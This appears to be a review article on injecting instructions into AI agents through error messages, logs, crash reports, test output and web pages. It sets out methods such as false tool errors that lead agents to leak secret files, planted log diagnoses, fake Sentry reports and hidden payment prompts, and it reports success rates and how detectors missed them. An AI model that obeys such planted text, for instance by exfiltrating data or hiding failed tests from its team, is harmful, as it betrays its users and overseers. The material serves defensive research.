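The designers of TLS kept the old padding so that existing software would keep working, and they added a rule to disguise failures. If a message has the wrong format, the server replaces the secret with a random value and continues. The connection fails later, with the same error that any client without the secret would receive.

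Nearly twenty years after the original attack, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, tested whether servers followed this rule. They sent each server one correctly formatted message and four with different flaws, then compared the responses. Of the 100 most popular domains, 27 were vulnerable, compared with about 2.8% of the top million. These are rough estimates, since the researchers kept improving their test while some companies were repairing their servers. They attribute the higher share among popular sites to vulnerable equipment from F5. Most smaller sites were probably safe because OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS software, followed the rule.

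Some of the vulnerable servers sent different error numbers, as in 1998. Others sent the same number every time but sent it twice when the format was wrong. Others closed the connection after one kind of message and let it time out after another. An administrator who compared only the text of the errors would have missed the last two differences.

Facebook's servers had such a flaw, and Böck and colleagues used it to sign a message with the private key of Facebook's web certificate without obtaining the key. Facebook installed a fix within a week. The researchers then left out the last messages of the exchange and found that the server waited for the missing messages only if the encrypted secret had the right format, so Facebook needed a second fix.

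Böck and colleagues concluded that trying to hide padding failures was the wrong strategy. Each new version of TLS had a longer and more complicated chapter on how to do it, and many companies still got it wrong. The researchers recommended that servers stop accepting secrets encrypted with RSA, a method the designers of TLS 1.3 had already decided to drop from the new version. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, told them that only about 1% of its connections still used the method.

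After Vaudenay's attack, TLS likewise kept the vulnerable combination of padding and encryption and relied on countermeasures. According to the TLS 1.2 specification, these still left a small timing difference. AlFardan and Paterson later showed that an attacker could exploit it.

A more thorough remedy is to check a message's authenticity before doing anything else with it. The sender attaches a short code that only someone with the right key can compute, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. Every altered message then fails at the same point, before the receiver looks at the padding. TLS already used such a code when Vaudenay wrote, but the sender added the padding after computing the code, so the receiver had to remove the padding before checking it.

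Vaudenay initially thought authentication was excessive and looked at simpler fixes. Encrypting everything twice didn't stop the attack. Adding a checksum to the padded message looked better, but David Wagner found that an attacker could get around it by persuading the sender to include chosen text in a genuine message. Vaudenay then recommended full authentication, although he had no formal proof that it would be enough.

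### Errors that reveal more than one bit

An error message that contains free text can reveal much more than a padding error. In error-based SQL injection, the attacker makes the injected database command fail and reads the resulting error message. These messages often quote the value that caused the error, so an attacker who can make a private value cause one may see that value in the reply. One error may reveal a whole password, while Vaudenay's attack takes an average of 128 tries per byte.

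MITRE's *CWE-209*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers error messages that contain sensitive information. A failed SQL injection, for instance, may return an error that shows the faulty query, including table names or even a password. In another example, a program that can't connect to its database prints the location of its settings file, which an attacker can then target. Differences between messages can also leak information, as when a login page reveals who has an account by responding differently to an unknown username than to a wrong password.

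MITRE distinguishes errors that a programmer writes from errors that the programming language or another part of the environment produces. Programmers don't directly control what the second type contains. The MCP library for TypeScript creates the same problem for agents when it turns an exception into text for the model.

MITRE mainly advises that error messages contain only details useful to their intended audience "and no one else". They should also be consistent and shouldn't reveal how the program detected the fault. MITRE acknowledges the need for balance, since overly cryptic messages will confuse users. OWASP's *Handle all Errors and Exceptions*, from a volunteer project that publishes widely used security guidance, recommends generic messages without debugging information. It also advises developers to deny access by default when an error occurs in a security check, so that an attacker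 can't get past the check by making it fail.

Whoever repairs the fault still needs the details. GitLab's *Generation of error message containing sensitive information* suggests showing the user a numbered error and an identifier for the request, which support staff can look up in a private log to find the cause. This stops the leak, provided that outsiders can't read the log. MITRE warns developers to plan for the possibility that outsiders might read it, and never to record passwords there.

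### False entries in a trusted log

Keeping details in a private log creates a different opportunity for attackers, because logs often record what outsiders typed. MITRE's *CWE-117* describes log injection, in which a program writes an outsider's input into a log without neutralizing characters that have a special meaning there. In its example, a web application expects a number, receives the word "twenty-one" and logs that it failed to read the value. If the input also contains a line break and a made-up event, such as a user logging out, the event appears in the log as a separate entry that looks genuine.

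*pyscg-0022*, part of a Python security guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives a similar example with failed logins. The attacker enters a username that contains a line break and a false record, so the log shows a failed login by the administrator that never took place.

The attacker doesn't need to see the log, because the harm comes from how people or programs respond to it. According to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, false entries can deceive administrators about how a system is behaving. An attacker could use them to hide a break-in or make someone else look responsible. If a program processes the log automatically, MITRE says, an attacker can add odd characters that make the file unreadable to the program or, in the worst case, insert commands and exploit a flaw in the program.

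The two standard remedies for log injection are encoding and input validation. Encoding turns special characters into harmless ones, so that a line break in the input appears as a visible symbol instead of starting a new line. The attacker's words remain in the log, but they stay inside their own entry. Input validation is stricter, because the program accepts only values that fit a specification and rejects or converts everything else. MITRE advises developers not to rely on a list of known bad inputs, since it will probably miss some.

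### Which remedies help an agent

These older attacks differ in who reads the error. An attacker who uses an oracle wants to receive information, while one who forges a log entry wants somebody else to receive it. Error-path injection belongs with log injection in this respect:

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Who reads the result | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error oracle | Altered messages | The attacker | One bit about a secret per reply |
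| Error-based SQL injection | Database commands | The attacker | Text from the database |
| Log injection | Words for a log entry | An administrator or a program | A reader who believes a false record |
| Error-path injection | Words for an error text | An agent | An action by the agent |

Vague errors stop leaks because they contain little that an attacker could use. They can also stop injection, because an error with fixed wording contains no outsider's words. A specific error such as "Your session has expired. Call ticket_login first." gives the same protection against quoted input if the tool's author wrote all of it in advance. Shortening it to "Operation failed." would add no protection against an outsider's words, and leaving out the explanation can prevent recovery, as it did for expired credentials and missing permissions in Xu and Wu's experiment.

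There is still a reason to keep the explanation from outsiders. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers who learned how an agent had failed did better on later attempts. MITRE's rule about the intended audience therefore still makes sense if the agent counts as part of that audience. A tool can explain a failure to the agent, while the application gives everyone else a generic reply. This is harder when the agent itself writes to outsiders, because an agent answering a customer's email, for example, might repeat details from an error it has just read.

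Private logs are safer for people to read than for agents. GitLab's arrangement relies on a person to look up the request and find the cause. If a company gives this job to an agent, a language model receives the details that the developers removed from the error message, along with any text from outsiders in the log. Following the advice on leaks may therefore make injection more likely, unless the log also separates quoted input from the program's own text.

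An agent that receives only an error number and advice to contact support can do little except pass the message on to its user, as many of Xu and Wu's agents did with steps they couldn't carry out.

Authentication can protect an agent from someone who impersonates a tool or changes its reply in transit, but not from a genuine tool that quotes a stranger. If a ticket service signs an error that includes the title of a customer's ticket, the signature shows that the service sent the error, but not that it wrote the title. Wagner's attack on the checksum exploited a similar gap, since the attacker's text was part of a message that a legitimate sender had prepared. Authentication also doesn't help against a malicious tool, which can sign its own errors.

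Log injection is the closest precedent for error-path injection. In both, an outsider's words appear in a record from a source that the reader has good reason to trust, and the damage depends on what the reader does next. Encoding works against forged log entries because the program that displays or processes the log has exact rules for where an entry ends. Language models have no such rules, so a model still reads an outsider's sentence even when it is inside quotation marks and every special character is encoded.

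*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, describes an attack on AI agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. The attack places plausible text in the logs without breaking their format, so strict formatting and ordinary input sanitization don't stop it. Encoding still helps because it prevents an outsider's words from looking like a separate message from the tool, but the agent may still act on them.

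The history of padding attacks suggests that removing a weakness is more reliable than disguising it, and checking input against a short list of accepted values removes this one. In MITRE's example, a program that expects a color should accept "red" or "blue" but reject "boat". If the program's errors quote only values from such a list, an attacker can't insert an instruction into them. This can't work for the title of a support ticket, which has to hold whatever the customer writes.

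## How can an outsider's words end up in an error the agent reads?

Controlling a tool requires the most access of any route for an error-path injection. Publishing a web page requires none, but the attacker has to wait for an agent to visit. The routes in between rely on a legitimate program to pass on an outsider's text.

| Route | Who writes the text | Who passes it on | Why the agent reads it |
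|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tool | The tool's author, or whoever runs the remote service behind it | The tool | Its own call has failed |
| Log | Anyone who can send the application a request | The application that records the failed request | It is looking for the cause of a fault |
| Error-tracking service | Anyone who copies a key from a website's code | The service and its MCP server | A developer has asked it to fix reported errors |
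| Test output | Anyone who can type into the application | The testing program | It has to summarize the failed tests |
| Web page | The site's owner | A search engine and a browsing tool | It is looking for a fix |

Researchers staged most of the documented attacks. Only the web pages came from real attackers, and the company that found the pages reported no agents fooled by them outside its own tests.

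### A tool that returns a false error

*Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), written for the security company CyberArk, demonstrates a false error with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description looks harmless, but when an agent calls the tool, it returns an error claiming that the sum requires the contents of a private file. The agent treated this as a normal step in fixing a failed call. It used a tool from another MCP server to read the file, which held a secret login key, and included the contents when it called the calculator again. The calculator then returned the right answer, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

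Researchers at Invariant Labs had already shown that an attacker could hide instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads before it calls any tool. A developer can check the description before connecting the tool, but an error message doesn't exist until the tool runs. A malicious tool can work normally during testing and return its false error only in real use. Kosman points out that agents may by then be making thousands of calls a minute, too many for a person to check.

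In Kosman's second demonstration, the tool contained no malicious code. It sent a date to a remote weather service and passed the reply to the agent, but the service was malicious and returned a fake error with instructions to provide the same private file. Reviewing the tool's code would not have revealed the attack. Many MCP tools work this way, as thin wrappers around an existing web API. Most of those APIs belong to companies that don't intend to steal from their customers, so an attack is more likely to come through a company that has been hacked or an obscure service that nobody vetted.

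Only the wording of the two false messages makes them look like errors. The calculator returns its message as an ordinary result, and the weather tool passes on the service's text without checking the status code, so MCP's `isError` flag would stay off in both cases. A client that treated only flagged results as suspect would miss them.

Kosman demonstrated that the attack can work but gave no success rates. Patel and Pai later measured the attack's success rate for their hostile code-search tool.

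### A log that quotes a stranger

An attacker who can't get a hostile tool connected to the agent may still be able to reach it through a legitimate application's records. Companies that run large websites collect telemetry, which includes logs, measurements such as memory use, and traces that follow a request from one part of the system to another. Some companies now have an agent read this telemetry when something breaks, find the cause, and either recommend a repair or carry it out. Pasquini and colleagues showed that an outsider using only the public side of the website could influence which repair the agent chose.

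The researchers assumed an attacker who has no special access, can't see the telemetry, and doesn't know which model or agent the company uses or whether a person approves the agent's repairs. The attack requires that the company use such an agent, that the application have a public interface, and that at least one record include something that came in through that interface. The researchers also assumed that the company had not prepared for this kind of attack, although they separately tested three products that detect prompt injection.

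Errors are a good way for attackers to get text into a log because programmers deliberately record the input that caused them. If someone tries to follow a user who doesn't exist, the application logs the name they entered so that an engineer can see it. The researchers' program, AIOpsDoom, explores a website and sends it many faulty requests containing the attacker's text, with no information about which ones the application will record. In one run on SocialNet, a social network built for testing, it made 120 requests and left 29 tainted records, which are records containing text from an untrusted party. The researchers counted them afterwards from inside the system, which a real attacker couldn't do.

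The faulty requests also prompt the agent to investigate. In the experiments, it started when more than 100 requests failed within a minute and set off an alert. The attacker had therefore caused the errors that the agent was investigating and had also planted text to explain them. That text gave a false cause and suggested a repair that would make the system less secure.

### How often the agents proposed the attacker's repair

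Pasquini and colleagues tested three kinds of harmful repair on three applications: SocialNet, the online shop AstronomyShop and the booking system HotelReservation. They used two agents from AIOpsLab, a standard set of tests for this kind of work. The ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and acting, while Flash also supervises its own workflow and can draw on past failures. Each agent ran on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and had at most 35 actions to read telemetry, run commands on the system and submit a solution.

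This made 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each one five times. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials, a share called the attack success rate. Each figure in the table is an average over all the other settings.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| SocialNet | 97% |
| AstronomyShop | 92% |
| HotelReservation | 82% |
| ReAct agent | 91% |
| Flash agent | 89% |
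| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Repair: add the attacker's software source | 88% |
| Repair: weaken a security setting | 88% |
| Repair: install an older version with a known flaw | 93% |

The application made the largest difference. In HotelReservation, an outsider's words could reach only the traces, and only as part of a web address. Web addresses can't contain spaces and many other characters, so the system replaced those characters with codes, and the agents often ignored the garbled result. AstronomyShop produced a lot of telemetry that outsiders couldn't affect, so the agent was less likely to open a tainted record. The attacker got about 22 tainted records for every 100 requests to HotelReservation and fewer than 6 from AstronomyShop, yet the attack did better on AstronomyShop, apparently because the tainted records there were readable.

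The published breakdown of the HotelReservation failures lists 13 runs, but a success rate of 82% over 60 trials would mean 11. The difference is too small to affect the overall finding.

GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at spotting advice that didn't belong in a log entry, but the attack still succeeded in 82.2% of the trials that combined GPT-4.1 with Flash, the most resistant pairing. Both models are now several generations old, and the experiment doesn't show how well current models would resist.

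Two features of the experiment favored the attacker. First, the applications had no real faults, so the only true alternative to the planted explanation was that someone was sending a flood of bad requests. In a real outage, the agent would also find evidence of the actual problem. Second, a trial counted as a success once the agent proposed the attacker's repair, whether or not a person would have approved it. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 decisions they checked by hand.

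The attacker doesn't need the alert. The researchers also tested agents that inspect the system on a schedule and had not been told that anything was wrong. They tested only the most resistant pairing this way, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

### Why a false diagnosis works where a command fails

To test how much the wording mattered, Pasquini and colleagues kept the harmful repair and the delivery method but replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections from public sources. They used SocialNet, the ReAct agent and GPT-4o, the easiest combination for the attacker, and turned off the model's external safeguards. None of the attempts succeeded. In 53.6% of them the agent recognized the text as malicious, often recommending countermeasures too. In 42.9% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, and in the rest it ran out of actions.

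An ordinary injection tries to replace the agent's task, and developers have trained recent models to resist that. A false diagnosis keeps the task and gives the agent the cause and repair it is looking for, in a record that fits the errors it can see. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of AI systems to take an easy route to whatever their designers reward, because the attacker places such a route where the agent will find it.

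Like a helpful error message, the planted text states a cause and gives a next step. An agent that has learned to use such messages well has no obvious reason to treat this one differently. But it could notice that a username is an odd place for advice about a web server, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of a false diagnosis over a command. Several of the standard injections were chatbot tricks that used invented role-plays and stories, which would look out of place in a server log. An attacker who wrote a command to fit the log might succeed more often.

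The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the planted text blamed the web server in general terms. The agent looked up the exact version the company was running and included the correct number in its report, although the attacker had never mentioned it. Pasquini and colleagues think such details make a harmful repair more likely to get past a person or an automated check. They didn't test this on human reviewers, but it is plausible, because reviewers look for accurate details about the company's own systems.

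Detectors did little better than the agents. The researchers ran three of them over every line that the agent received:

| Detector | Share of planted texts it flagged |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's PromptShields | 0% |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 15% |

None of the three detectors flagged a harmless line by mistake, so they weren't simply unreliable. They are designed to recognize attempts to redirect a model, and a sentence that blames a web server and recommends an update doesn't look like one. A detector would have had to investigate the web server itself to know that the sentence was false.

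### Error reports that anyone can submit

In a log, the attacker's words sit inside a record that the application wrote, but some services accept the whole record from outside. Sentry, a popular error-tracking tool, collects crash reports from its customers' applications. Many of these crashes happen in visitors' browsers, so a website that uses Sentry includes a key in its public code that lets browsers send reports. The key can't be used to read anything, and Sentry tells its customers that it is safe to publish.

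Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker can use the key. The attacker copies it and submits a report of a crash that never happened, with a section that looks like Sentry's own advice for fixing it. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the open issues in Sentry, the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, reads the false advice and runs a program chosen by the attacker. The program runs on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions, which can expose passwords, cloud access keys and the addresses of private code.

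Tenet found 2,388 organizations whose keys would have let someone send them a false report, but the count doesn't show that anyone had done so. In Tenet's tests, researchers sent the false reports, and more than 100 agents acted on the planted errors. Tenet says that some of these agents belonged to real organizations, from independent developers to a Fortune 500 company. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives a success rate of 85% in controlled tests and lists Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the agents affected, but doesn't give the number of trials. Tenet is a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, so its figures need more support than Pasquini and colleagues' do, but the route is easy to understand from how Sentry works.

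According to Tenet, Sentry acknowledged the problem on the day it was told, 3 June 2026, but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible." It did add a filter for one specific piece of text. Sentry's position has some justification, because a service that gathers crash reports from strangers' browsers has no simple way to check that a crash took place. If it stopped accepting those reports, it would miss the errors its customers pay it to find. Forkast cites VentureBeat's reporting that Datadog, PagerDuty and Jira, which companies use to monitor systems and track faults, follow the same pattern.

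### A customer's note in a failing test

A test result can also contain a stranger's words, though programmers tend to trust test results even more than logs because they wrote the tests. In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) built an example around Cypress, a program that tests websites by operating them in a browser. A small page of customer orders was supposed to shorten each delivery note to 40 characters. It showed one customer's 407-character note in full, so the test that checked the shortening failed. When such a test fails, Cypress reports both the expected text and the text it found, so its 620-character error message included the whole note.

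An agent then read the results to write a summary for the team. The note began like a normal delivery instruction, but the rest was addressed to the AI assistant. It described the failure as a known false alarm and included instructions to leave it out of the summary, send its details to an outside address, use other tools, and put a link carrying the run's data in the summary.

Mikhalev ran this 55 times between 8 and 29 November 2026 with three open models, each of which assessed the failure 165 times. One model acted on the note in 156 of its assessments, or about 95%, and the other two did so in 12 and 9. The agent had no login details for Cypress or for the team's chat service, and it could post only through a separate program. These and other restrictions stopped every attempt to carry out the note's request.

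The two more resistant models copied the note into nearly every summary they wrote. This is harmless if the next reader is a person who finds the note odd. But if the next reader is an agent, it receives the customer's words in a message from another agent, one step further from the order form where they started.

Mikhalev used a demonstration system that nobody uses for real work and repeated a single note, so the figures compare three models on one attack. They still complicate the finding that agents notice undisguised commands. Mikhalev's note gave the assistant plain commands, and one model followed them nearly every time, whereas GPT-4o followed none of the standard injections in Pasquini and colleagues' logs. The models were different, and Mikhalev's note also gave a false explanation of the failure, which may have made its commands easier to accept.

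In Mikhalev's example, the agent could cause some of the harm without sending anything, just by writing the summary, which is its one permitted action. If the summary leaves out a failed test, the team may release software that it would otherwise have held back.

Cypress could shorten the text it quotes, but an engineer needs to see what was on the page to repair it. Mikhalev argues that because people had read these messages for years without harm, nobody asked who controlled the text in them when teams added agents as readers.

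### Pages that offer a fix

When an error message doesn't explain enough, an agent with a browsing tool may search the web for it, as a programmer would. An attacker can prepare a page for that search without contacting the company that runs the agent. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two live campaigns that hid instructions for AI agents in web pages. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, described both as active on 6 July 2026.

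In one campaign, attackers made a site that looked like documentation for a Python library and filled it with search terms about installing packages and fixing problems with them, so that it would rank at the top of search results. The page named an error about a missing license key and presented a three-dollar payment as the fix. The attackers put some of this text outside the visible area of the page, where a person wouldn't see it but a program reading the page's code would, and named the hidden block after the traceback of a failed program. They also repeated the claim in a part of the page that describes its contents to search engines. Some agents may trust that part more than ordinary text.

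Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the fraud was aimed at programmers as well as agents. Zscaler linked the site to ten GitHub repositories, each leading to a similar page. It didn't report that any program had produced the license error, so the error may have been made up as well.

Zscaler then built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and sent it to the page with each of 26 models. The agent had no spending limit and used no real money. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The test gives a rough idea of which models are vulnerable, but a company that let an agent spend money would normally set a limit or require approval. A three-dollar payment might be small enough to get through even with those safeguards.

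The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to treat the imitation as the official site. It didn't involve errors, but the test results are relevant. When Zscaler also gave the models the real DeBank site, none of them accepted the fake. Without the real site, one model was fooled when it saw the fake among other sources, and another when it saw the fake alone. An agent looking up an unfamiliar error often has the same disadvantage, because it may have no official page to compare with the one it has found.

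These pages are the clearest evidence that criminals have begun to write for agents that are trying to solve a problem. It is uncertain whether the criminals have made any money from the pages. The cryptocurrency account named on the payment page had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the page, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks.

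## Do agents obey error messages more readily than other text?

An outsider's words can reach an agent through an error, a log, a web page or a search result. Patel and Pai argue that errors are especially dangerous because they carry "implicit authority". They suggest that an agent that reads an error starts looking for a fix and becomes less careful about whose instructions it follows. If they are right, an agent is more likely to follow an attacker's instruction when it is disguised as an error, and developers should guard error messages more closely than other tool results.

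The hypothesis combines three claims: that agents follow an instruction more often when it appears in an error than in a successful result, that they do so because they are reasoning about how to correct a problem, and that this is true of agents in general. There is reasonable evidence that some models obey errors more readily, but at least one strong model obeyed them much less readily than other text, and the cause is still a guess.

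### One hostile tool and four models

Patel and Pai gave each agent five tools, for searching code, reading files, sending email, making web requests and logging in. The attacker controlled only the search tool. When the agent called it, the tool's reply contained an instruction to email information to an outside address. The agent's own instructions were neutral about errors and allowed it to retry, try another approach or ask the user for guidance.

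An agent counted as complying if it sent the email, or if it made no tool call but proposed sending it. More than 80% of responses contained real tool calls, so scoring rarely required interpreting an agent's text.

The researchers started with one error message and varied the kind of failure, the tone, the amount of official-looking detail, the layout and the urgency. They built each new round from the three variants that had worked best. They did this separately for each model, producing about 40 error messages each time. For comparison, they wrote three replies in which the search succeeded and a planted instruction came with the results. The table shows how often the agents complied.

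| Model | Three successful replies | First error message | All error variants | Best error variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| Average | 16.7% | 50% | 46% | 100% |

Patel and Pai emphasize that the first error message tripled average compliance, from 16.7% to 50%, and that one round of changes was enough to reach 100% on every model. They treat the difference in compliance between errors and successful replies as a direct measure of implicit authority.

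### How much the averages can support

Both averages come from very few results. The 16.7% is two successes in twelve. Qwen3-Coder followed two of the three successful replies, and the other models followed none. The 50% comes from a single message that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1. GPT-5.5 stayed at zero, and Qwen3-Coder fell from 67% to zero, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

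Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Four of the 16 pairings of a message with a model ended in compliance. If those four were distributed at random, the error message would account for at least two of them about 24% of the time.

The 100% in the last column has a different problem. It is the result for the best of many errors, but it is compared with results for three successful replies that nobody tried to improve. A message with a 5% chance of working on each try has an 87% chance of working at least once in 40 tries, but a 14% chance in three. The agents complied in the first round, so the search did not need all 40 tries, but the successful replies did not get even one round of changes.

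Refining an attack can matter far more than the type of message that carries it. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious MCP tools that tried to steal information, tamper with files or derail the agent's task. On the model GLM-4.6, tools written in a single attempt achieved these goals in an average of 2.4% of tasks, while tools refined over many attempts on the same model achieved them in 74.4%. The agents also called the refined tools about twice as often, which explains only a small part of the thirtyfold increase.

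When Li and colleagues tried the refined tools on four other models without adapting them, the average fell to 24.5%. GPT-5 called the tools in most tasks, but the attacks never achieved two of their three goals on it and achieved the third in 22% of tasks. The published averages combine errors with other replies, so they don't directly test whether agents obey error messages more readily. They do show that refining a message can by itself make a large difference when it is compared with an unrefined one.

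It is fairer to compare the successful replies in Patel and Pai's data with all the error variants, including those that failed. On Qwen3-Coder the rates are then nearly the same, at 67% for the successful replies and 65% for the errors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, the zeros in the first column mean little. If a successful reply had the same chance of working as the average error, all three successful replies would fail 38% of the time on Gemini and 46% of the time on GPT-5.5. Three failures would be surprising only on GLM-5.1, where the probability is about 4%.

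Even this comparison slightly favors the errors, since the search kept building on the variants that worked. The first round avoids most of that bias because it came before any selection. Patel and Pai list nine changed messages from that round, and the agents complied in 20 of the 36 pairings of a message with a model. This is well above two in twelve and is the best evidence in the study that the errors worked better than the successful replies. However, the nine messages were very similar, and the list omits some changes the method allowed.

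The study also can't show how consistently an agent responds to the same message. For each model, the average compliance equals the share of variants that scored 100%, so every other variant scored 0%. The agents may have been perfectly consistent, but running each message only once would produce the same pattern.

### An error also withholds the result

Patel and Pai describe the planted instructions as identical in the errors and the successful replies, but their published example of a successful reply differs from the first error. The reply contains the search results that the agent wanted and gives a different reason for sending the email. The error contains no results and presents sending the email as a requirement for trying again.

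An agent trying only to finish its task therefore has a reason to follow the error and no reason to follow the note attached to a successful search. This could make it comply with errors more often even if it doesn't especially trust them. The agent may be responding to the obstacle, much as a person might fill in a pointless form because a website won't continue without it.

The agents' warnings fit this explanation better than the idea of lowered caution. No model flagged the instruction as suspicious in the successful replies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged it in 45% of the error variants and GPT-5.5 in 51%. If errors made agents less careful, one would expect fewer warnings. An instruction that seems to block the task is hard to overlook, so agents may be more likely both to obey it and to suspect it. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder flagged only about 3% of the variants, so their results support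 neither view.

GPT-5.5 also flagged the instruction in 44% of the cases where it complied, so a failure to notice the problem does not explain those cases.

The effect of official-looking detail is harder to interpret. Adding references to policies or a tone of urgency increased compliance mainly in the models that already complied most often. This might mean that error messages already carry enough authority without these additions, or that authority was never the main cause of compliance. The only listed change that worked on all four models was to the message's layout. A reply that reports success can have the same layout, but Patel and Pai did not report testing one.

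### Looking for a corrective way of reasoning

To find out why the agents complied, Patel and Pai read the reasoning that GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before they acted. They chose five error messages that had worked on at least one model. They showed each message to both models three times in its structured form, with separate fields for the status and the text, and three times as plain text.

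GLM-5.1 treated the instruction as a necessary step in its work in 53% of the structured cases and in none of the plain-text ones. With plain text, it sometimes remarked that the instruction looked suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended either to recognize a possible attempt to steal data and refuse, or to comply without mentioning safety.

This result suggests that the format of a message affects how a model classifies it. But the plain versions still described a failure, and GLM-5.1 called one of them an "error message" in its reasoning. The experiment therefore compares two formats of an error, while the hypothesis is about errors and successes. The choice of messages also favored the structured format, because all five had already worked in that format, with no similar selection for plain text.

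A model's written reasoning may also leave out what led to its decision. Patel and Pai accept that a distinct corrective mode is "speculative" and that confirming it would require studying what happens inside the models. Their results are compatible with such a mode, but also with an agent that simply does what seems necessary to get its search results.

### Agents that had another way to search

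Patel and Pai then sent the same messages to two coding tools, Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both identified the instructions as attempts to steal data, followed none of them, and carried on with the user's task.

The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the products have protections that the bare models lacked, including instructions stored with the project and a requirement that the user approve risky commands. The other is that both products can search files without the attacker's tool. When that tool failed, the agent used its own search, so it no longer needed whatever the attacker had promised in the error message.

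The test can't separate these explanations because both products had both advantages. If the substitute tool made the difference, that would be evidence that agents obey errors out of need rather than deference, since an error with authority of its own should still have some influence on an agent that can finish the task another way. Patel and Pai suspect that the products might have been less resistant if they had lacked search tools of their own.

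Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had also followed the fewest error variants, at 28% and 23%. No product in the test used GLM-5.1 or Qwen3-Coder, so the results don't show whether the same protections would work for a more compliant model.

### False errors in a larger benchmark

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had already tested false errors on a much larger scale in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They ran ten models through 2,000 attacks of twelve types, using working MCP tools. They judged most attacks by checking the agent's workspace afterwards, for instance to see whether a file had changed.

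Three of the attack types are useful here because they deliver similar instructions in different ways. In the false-error attack, a hostile tool returns an error with an instruction that the agent must supposedly follow to get its result. In user impersonation, the hostile tool returns a message, written as if by the user, with a more urgent task. In retrieval injection, the tool is legitimate, but a document it reads contains the instruction alongside the information the user wanted. The table gives the attack success rates.

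| Model | False error | User impersonation | Text planted in a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.1% | 43.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2% | 63.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% | 68.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.9% | 34.1% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.3% | 65.6% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.9% | 46.9% | 40% |
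| GPT-4o mini | 64.9% | 91.8% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 30% |
| Average | 39.2% | 45.7% | 20% |

False errors succeeded more often than planted text on nine of the ten models, and their average success rate was almost twice as high. This supports the claim that agents obey errors more readily than instructions inside a successful result. But the comparison has the same weakness as Patel and Pai's, because the document gave the agent what it had requested and the false error did not. The estimates for planted text are also rough. The percentages are all multiples of five, which is consistent with 20 trials per model, whereas each of the other two attacks had roughly 300.

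The comparison with user impersonation is closer, since both messages come from the same kind of hostile tool and both replace the result. False errors had no general advantage here, doing better on four models and worse on six. They were ahead by almost 20 percentage points on Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but behind by about 37 on Llama 3.3. Each attack used one fixed wording, so part of this variation may come from how individual models react to those wordings.

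GPT-5 is the clearest exception to the general tendency of agents to obey false errors more readily than other text. It followed about 1.3% of false errors, compared with 30% of the instructions planted in documents and 48.9% of those planted in a tool's description. A false error was one of the least effective ways to deliver an instruction to this model. GPT-5 may have learned to reject that specific style of error, so a better disguise might have worked. But Li and colleagues also found that it resisted replies they had refined on another model.

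### Why one attack score is not enough

Most research on indirect prompt injection can't answer the question because it doesn't report errors separately. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an example. It has three main measures:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Utility without attack | The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes |
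| Utility under attack | The share of cases in which it completes the user's task correctly although a planted instruction is present |
| Attack success | The share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved |

An agent could resist every attack by ignoring everything its tools return, but it would then be useless, so resistance to attacks and usefulness should be measured together. AgentDojo does not report separate results for error messages and successful tool outputs, so its scores can't show whether a planted instruction works better in one than in the other. Zhang and colleagues also class it as a benchmark that covers a narrow range of attacks.

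Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of user tasks completed under attack by the share of attacks resisted. GPT-5 completed 84.3% of the tasks and resisted 62.8% of the attacks, for a combined score of 53.0%, the highest of the ten models. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed slightly more tasks, at 86.4%, but resisted so few attacks that its score was only 33.7%.

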